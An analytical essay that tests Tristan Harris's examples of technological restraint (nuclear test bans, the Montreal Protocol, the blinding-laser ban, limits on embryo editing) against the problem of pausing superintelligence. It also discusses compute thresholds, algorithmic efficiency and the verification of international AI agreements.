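The restraint has lasted partly because the nuclear powers found another substitute. The United States stopped testing in 1992 and now checks its warheads with computer simulations, lasers and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. It also has a selfish reason to hold back. It has data from more than a thousand past tests, far more than any other country, and experts told Losey (2025, *Experts*) that if it resumed testing, others would follow and get a chance to catch up.

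Still, no country except North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, even though no comprehensive test ban treaty is in force. This is better evidence for Harris than the treaty he mentions. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that runs the monitoring network, would agree with him that this restraint was a choice. His August article, *Ограничение испытаний было сознательным выбором* ("Limiting tests was a conscious choice") (Floyd, 2026), calls on the remaining countries to ratify the comprehensive treaty.

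### The ozone layer

Harris says that people could also have given up on the hole in the ozone layer, but that countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol "just before we would have lost our ability to act forever".

The story starts in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. These gases were cheap, nontoxic and hard to burn, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Because CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. The chlorine (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

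Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so it can start again, and a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

For eleven years, ozone loss from CFCs was predicted but not clearly measured. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway still restricted CFC sprays in the late 1970s. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna, promising research and cooperation but no cuts. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third each spring, a larger loss than any model had predicted.

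When two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs, changing winds or the solar cycle had caused the ozone hole. That same month, a research aircraft flew into the hole from Chile and found that ozone dropped where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations, rose. The team announced its results about two weeks after the signing. The governments had acted on a credible theory and a frightening measurement before they could connect the two. Harris's account is more accurate here than it is for nuclear tests, though the clarity he describes was incomplete when the governments signed.

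Cutting CFCs was also unusually easy. A few chemical companies made most of them, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Spray cans could use other propellants. Substitutes for use in refrigerators were not yet on the market, but the companies believed they could produce them within several years if regulation guaranteed customers, and DuPont publicly supported international limits in 1986. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if America had made the cuts alone, the estimated benefit was about $1.4 trillion. Holding back alone is the worst outcome for a builder in the two-builder example, but the United States would have gained far more than it spent by doing so in 1987.

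Other countries had less reason to join, so members agreed to stop trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which meant that a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for their factories to convert. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The original target was only to halve CFC use by the end of the century, but members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on substances the treaty already covers, and the change binds all members without new ratification. As the evidence and the substitutes improved, they agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by 1996 in rich countries. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol.

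The ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to a 2022 scientific assessment sponsored by the UN's environment and weather agencies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. American government scientists ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fifth smallest since 1992.

Somebody did cheat. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had risen by about 25 percent since 2012, though countries were reporting almost no production. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency then got Chinese foam makers to admit to using it. In 2019 another team used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. China cracked down, and by 2019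 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The system worked, but the cheating went on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it, and scientists never located the source of much of the remaining increase.

Harris is wrong to speak of losing the ability to act forever. NASA scientists who modeled a world without limits on CFCs found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. But ozone forms again once the chlorine from CFCs declines, so governments could still have acted in 1997 or 2007. The delay would have caused a great deal of cancer and, because CFCs last for decades, postponed recovery by decades.

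Fear started the negotiations, and cheap substitutes and the treaty's terms turned a modest first cut into a ban. The order matters for Harris's argument because DuPont committed in 1988 to ending CFC production, after better evidence had come in and when it expected to sell the replacements.

### The Indus and smallpox

Harris also likes to mention two occasions when enemies cooperated. India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960 and kept it through three wars. The treaty mostly divides the rivers between them, three each, so neither has to rely much on the other's goodwill. India suspended it in April 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, so it is no longer a simple success. The second occasion was the eradication of smallpox. The Soviet Union proposed it in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led the World Health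 Organization's campaign, which succeeded in the late 1970s. But vaccinating people required no one to give up an advantage, and the Soviet Union was meanwhile secretly producing smallpox as a weapon, as a former deputy director of its biological weapons organization later disclosed.

### A detector for AI

Fallout and CFCs escaped into air that other countries could sample. Training an AI model releases nothing so distinctive, so researchers look for the advanced chips it needs and the large, power-hungry data centers that house them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers how to locate the chips, how to confirm that a known data center is not carrying out a large training run, and how to check that safety test results are genuine. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin School, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions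 and still concludes that countries could probably verify rules on data centers within a few years with a serious effort. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also think independent auditors could check limits on frontier development.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a team of Chinese and Western researchers, are more guarded in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They consider human oversight, technical proofs and monitoring built into the infrastructure, and say that some of these methods are much less mature than others. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that companies' own reports cannot replace outside checks, and the CFC-11 case supports this. The report also recommends protecting whistleblowers, as Harris does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) goes further by considering how to protect them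 from their own governments, which would matter a good deal in China and possibly elsewhere.

Chips are also easy to hide, which is a problem for the proposals. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, then 30,000 of them, a fifteenth of the smuggled total, could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months.

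Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent gains in capability have come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing. A limit on computing power therefore weakens over time. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations because a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷. If methods become three times as efficient every year, the capability will take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations after two years and fall below the limit soon afterward. The rate is illustrative, but any steady improvement eventually has the same effect.

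The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. Forum user Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that the strongest Claude models had used more than 10²⁶ operations. He is right that the figure does not make limits useless. But members of an agreement would have to keep lowering the limits, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs, and each reduction would bring smaller data centers under inspection.

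Restricting computing power may also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. In this model, cutting research computing by nine-tenths while labor stays the same would slow progress by about 65 percent. If AI systems then did ten times as much research labor, however, the pace would rise to about 1.3 times the original. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs. Inspectors would have more trouble finding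 a small research group than a large data center.

Companies might instead measure the models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that it takes no account of the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check figures such as how much of its research AI performs, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These evaluators would be something like resident inspectors, but they could work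 only at a company that had invited them.

### A substitute for AI

Refrigerator owners wanted cold food and did not care about CFCs. Similarly, much of what people want from AI may not require more powerful general systems. Scher and colleagues would keep today's safe applications available, and specialized systems could still search for drugs. But halting more powerful general systems would mean losing whatever benefits only they could bring, and nobody knows how large those benefits are.

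Companies and governments that want to be ahead of their rivals are harder to satisfy. The founders of Mechanize argue that restraint works when a technology has a good substitute, and both test bans and the Montreal Protocol fit their view. A government that races only because it fears another government's AI might stop if it had proof that the other had stopped. Reliable verification would remove much of its reason to race, as new refrigerants gave DuPont an alternative to CFCs. A government that races because it wants to dominate has no such alternative. It would stop only if it expected a penalty or believed that it could not control what it was building.

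## Blinding lasers, edited embryos and other technologies held back early

Fallout and CFCs were already doing damage when governments acted, but Harris also cites technologies that countries stopped early, which is closer to what he wants for AI. In The Diary Of A CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes* (2025), he says that "we didn't build cobalt bombs, we didn't build blinding laser weapons". His example in the TED talk is germline editing, which changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit.

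The cobalt bomb is weak evidence for restraint. The physicist Leo Szilard described it in 1950 as a hydrogen bomb wrapped in cobalt, which the explosion would turn into fallout that stayed dangerous for decades. He wanted to show that people could now make a weapon able to kill everyone. As far as anyone knows, no country has built one, but countries had little reason to, because armies have little use for land that nobody can enter and ordinary nuclear weapons already frighten an enemy enough.

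### Blinding lasers

Countries built blinding lasers, or weapons very close to them. In 1995 the Chinese state company Norinco was offering a tripod-mounted laser, the ZM-87, for sale and advertised that it could injure eyes two or three kilometers away. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser. Its official purpose was to find and disable enemy gunsights and cameras, but Human Rights Watch warned that it could also blind people.

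Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross then held meetings with laser specialists, eye doctors and military experts. It argued that a soldier blinded by a laser would stay blind for life, because no surgery could repair the damage, and that cheap lasers would eventually reach criminals and terrorists. The United States resisted a ban until September 1995, when Defense Secretary William Perry renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. Governments adopted the ban in Vienna on October 13. The day before, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, the Pentagon announced it was canceling the Army's hand-held system.

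The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, prohibits the use of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Members also may not transfer such weapons to anyone. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of sight that leaves vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes.

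This wording leaves a great deal legal. Because the ban depends on what the designer intended, armies can keep laser rangefinders and target designators, even though these can injure someone who looks into the beam. They can also use dazzlers, which overwhelm a person's sight temporarily, and lasers aimed at optical equipment. The ban covers only weapons designed to blind unenhanced vision, which excludes the vision of a soldier looking through binoculars, even though binoculars concentrate the light. Laser Focus World reports that humanitarian groups objected to this loophole. Members must take feasible precautions against blinding people by accident, but such accidents don't count as violations. They may be hard to avoid, since even a low-power beam can destroy the part of the retina that sees fine detail, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Members may also develop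 and stockpile the forbidden weapons, as long as they don't use them or pass them on.

Armies therefore gave up very little. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead, and goggles can filter out a known wavelength. American troops relied heavily on optical sights, so they had a lot to lose if cheap lasers spread. In the two-builder example, a side that holds back alone gets 0, but an army that gave up blinding lasers alone would have done almost as well as if everyone had, so it hardly needed to trust its rivals. This probably explains why governments accepted a ban without inspections.

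The ban has held fairly well. More than a hundred countries have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China, and there has been no confirmed wartime use since of a laser designed to blind permanently. Disputes are mostly over what the protocol permits. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a green laser, and China replied that its crew had only been measuring distance and speed. The International Committee of the Red Cross credits the protocol with stopping these weapons before they became widespread, though armies might have lost interest anyway.

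Harris is still right that revulsion mattered. The Pentagon had paid for a laser it wanted, but it changed its policy after campaigners made people imagine being blinded.

### The same convention and autonomous weapons

The ICRC wants governments to repeat this success with autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In 2013, members of the convention agreed to discuss these weapons, and they held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to start developing rules.

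Countries at the UN talks on AI weapons did not agree that the rules would be binding. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the members decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). They have until 2028 to do this. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement" but spoke of a glass "half full or half empty" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

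Campaigners blame the convention's consensus rule, which lets any one of its 128 members block a decision, but the convention also worked by consensus in 1995. The attitude of the countries that make the weapons has changed since then. China and the United States each had a laser ready or nearly ready and accepted a ban anyway, whereas The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the reluctant countries are those that already have autonomous weapons technology.

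They are reluctant because these weapons are useful. A drone that can choose its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, and one operator can send out many of them. In the Diary Of A CEO interview, Harris describes the reasoning that an army without autonomous weapons is "just going to lose" to armies that have them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which disgust at the weapons can't resolve on its own.

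Autonomous weapons are also harder to define than blinding lasers. An engineer can make a good guess at a laser's purpose from its power and wavelength. But a drone that waits for human orders may start attacking by itself after a software update, and no inspector would see the change from outside.

Governments are also starting later than they did with lasers. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, reports that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross said that a race toward greater autonomy was "already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Deployment is not yet widespread, so the convention's members can still act fairly early, but each year of fighting gives armies more evidence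 of what they would give up by accepting limits on these weapons.

### Edited embryos

Harris says in the TED talk that germline editing might have led to a race for designer babies and super soldiers. He says that "even the US and China coordinated to prevent that kind of research" once it became clear that editing risked off-target effects, which are changes that an editing tool makes in the wrong part of the genome.

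Scientists came closest to the coordination Harris describes. In December 2015, the national science academies of the United States and China and Britain's Royal Society held a summit in Washington. Its organizers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. Their statement was not binding and did not call for an end to laboratory research.

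Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. He had used the editing tool CRISPR to try to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV usually uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the girls took on unknown risks for little benefit. The experiment's data also suggested that the edits differed from the natural mutation they were meant to imitate, and possibly from one cell to another. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within days. A third edited child was later born to another couple in the experiment. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally.

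This history complicates Harris's argument that shared clarity about a risk leads to restraint. Researchers already understood the risk of off-target edits in 2015, and He Jiankui edited embryos anyway. The scandal and his prison sentence probably did more than the warning to deter others.

Since December 2015 the US Congress has attached a rider to annual spending laws that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would use embryos with heritable changes, and researchers can't lawfully run such a trial without the agency's review. But the rider creates no crime, lapses unless Congress renews it, and doesn't restrict privately funded laboratory research. China had only guidelines against implanting edited embryos when He Jiankui did it. An amendment to its criminal law made this a crime in March 2021, with sentences of up to seven years.

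No single treaty covers all these measures. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 prohibits heritable changes to the genome, but neither the United States nor China has joined it. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium, which governments did not adopt. Each government would have voluntarily promised not to allow edited embryos to be used in pregnancies for a fixed period.

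The United States and China have each restricted embryo editing, as have many other countries. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, five of them with exceptions, and that no country explicitly permitted them. These restrictions support Harris's argument in one way, because they show that rivals can hold back without first negotiating a treaty.

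But it was easy to hold back from editing embryos. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test their embryos and implant a healthy one. Thousands of genetic variants influence traits such as intelligence, so a few edits would make little difference. Even a government that wanted super soldiers would have to wait about twenty years for them to grow up. The founders of Mechanize make the same point about human cloning.

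Some companies now want to edit embryos anyway. Manhattan Genomics, which Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli founded in New York in 2025, hopes to correct mutations that cause disease. Preventive, a San Francisco company led by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, announced that October that it had raised about $30 million to research whether embryo editing can be safe. Its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. Harrington said the company would not try to start a pregnancy until it had shown the method was safe.

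In May 2025 three organizations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, asked for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They argue that the technique is still unsafe and that few patients need it. As of late 2026 there is still no global treaty, so a company that finds its own country's law too strict can look for a country with looser rules.

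Safety was a good reason to stop, but that reason weakens as the tools improve. Harris might not mind, since he wants to pause superintelligence only until scientists agree that it can be safe. However, the people who decide that a technology is safe enough may have invested in it.

### Studies of technologies people resisted

A few hand-picked cases cannot show how often restraint works, so several researchers have looked for more. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, lists many in her essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). They include nuclear power, geoengineering, genetically modified food and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators effectively barred human trials of those vaccines for decades after an early vaccine seemed to cause harm. Grace also lists the genetic modification of people but,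 unlike Harris, says countries have mostly avoided it without explicitly coordinating.

AI Impacts followed the essay with a project on "resisted technological temptations". Its researchers looked for technologies that people slowed down or didn't use despite the promise of large gains, and examined the incentives and the reasons for holding back. During the pandemic, for example, scientists could have tested COVID vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, but governments relied on ordinary trials. Jeffrey Heninger, who worked on the project, argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) that regulation can stop progress in one industry while the rest of society carries on. American regulation helped make nuclear power expensive, for instance, without turning the country into a police state.

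In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law and governance, gathers historical cases in which states, companies or inventors held back from technologies that looked powerful. He concludes that restraint is more common than people assume. People are less likely to remember a canceled bomb than one that was built. Maas also considers how historians can distinguish restraint from technical failure or lack of interest, and he is cautious about applying the older cases to AI.

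This work refutes the claim that people always build whatever they can profit from. It can't show how often restraint succeeds, because a collection of restrained technologies leaves out failed attempts at restraint. The motives are also mixed. American utilities, for example, stopped ordering reactors partly because of regulation and partly because demand for electricity had slowed and construction costs had risen.

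The main objection is that people hold back only from technologies that offer little advantage, a description that fits blinding lasers and edited embryos well. Maas and Grace can reply that the advantage often looked large at the time, and that it seems small now partly because nobody pursued the technology. For instance, the United States spent years planning to dig harbors and canals with nuclear explosions before giving up in the 1970s.

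Nuclear weapons are a stronger reply. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Sweden worked toward a bomb for about two decades before giving up, and South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their programs under American pressure. These governments had serious enemies nearby and saw a use for the bomb.

But South Korea also relied on an American promise to defend it, and Sweden could reasonably expect some protection from the West. The countries already leading the nuclear race kept their own weapons. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) recounts the failure of the Baruch Plan, an early attempt to put nuclear technology under international control, and the test-ban and nonproliferation regimes that governments later set up. This suggests that the United States and China might find it easier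 to keep other countries from building superintelligence than to stop themselves.

The pause on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, is a better match for what Harris wants. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments because they feared creating dangerous microbes. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules but to keep the most dangerous experiments off limits. The technology later became the basis of a huge industry, so the researchers were delaying something valuable. But the pause lasted only months, and academic scientists who knew one another still did most of the work.

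AI companies already have customers, investors and military clients. In the Diary Of A CEO interview, Harris says a technology is harder to govern the closer it is to "the center of GDP", and that AI brings scientific and military advantages as well as economic growth.

Under a ban on superintelligence alone, companies would give up only future profits, as Sweden gave up a bomb it had not yet built. But superintelligence would probably develop from products that earn more with each improvement. Companies can see within months what a rival has gained from such products, whereas a rival that edited embryos would have to wait a generation to learn what it had gained.

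Grace answers that the value of a technology has to include the chance that it destroys its owner. She uses several simple models of an AI race to show that racing is not always the best choice, even for a selfish builder. If the danger is high enough, a builder may do better by holding back even when others race, because its own effort would make disaster more likely. A large prize usually encourages builders to race, and only those who believe the danger is that high would have this reason to hold back. Campaigners against blinding lasers could describe an injury that generals understood, while AI builders still disagree about whether they would lose control.
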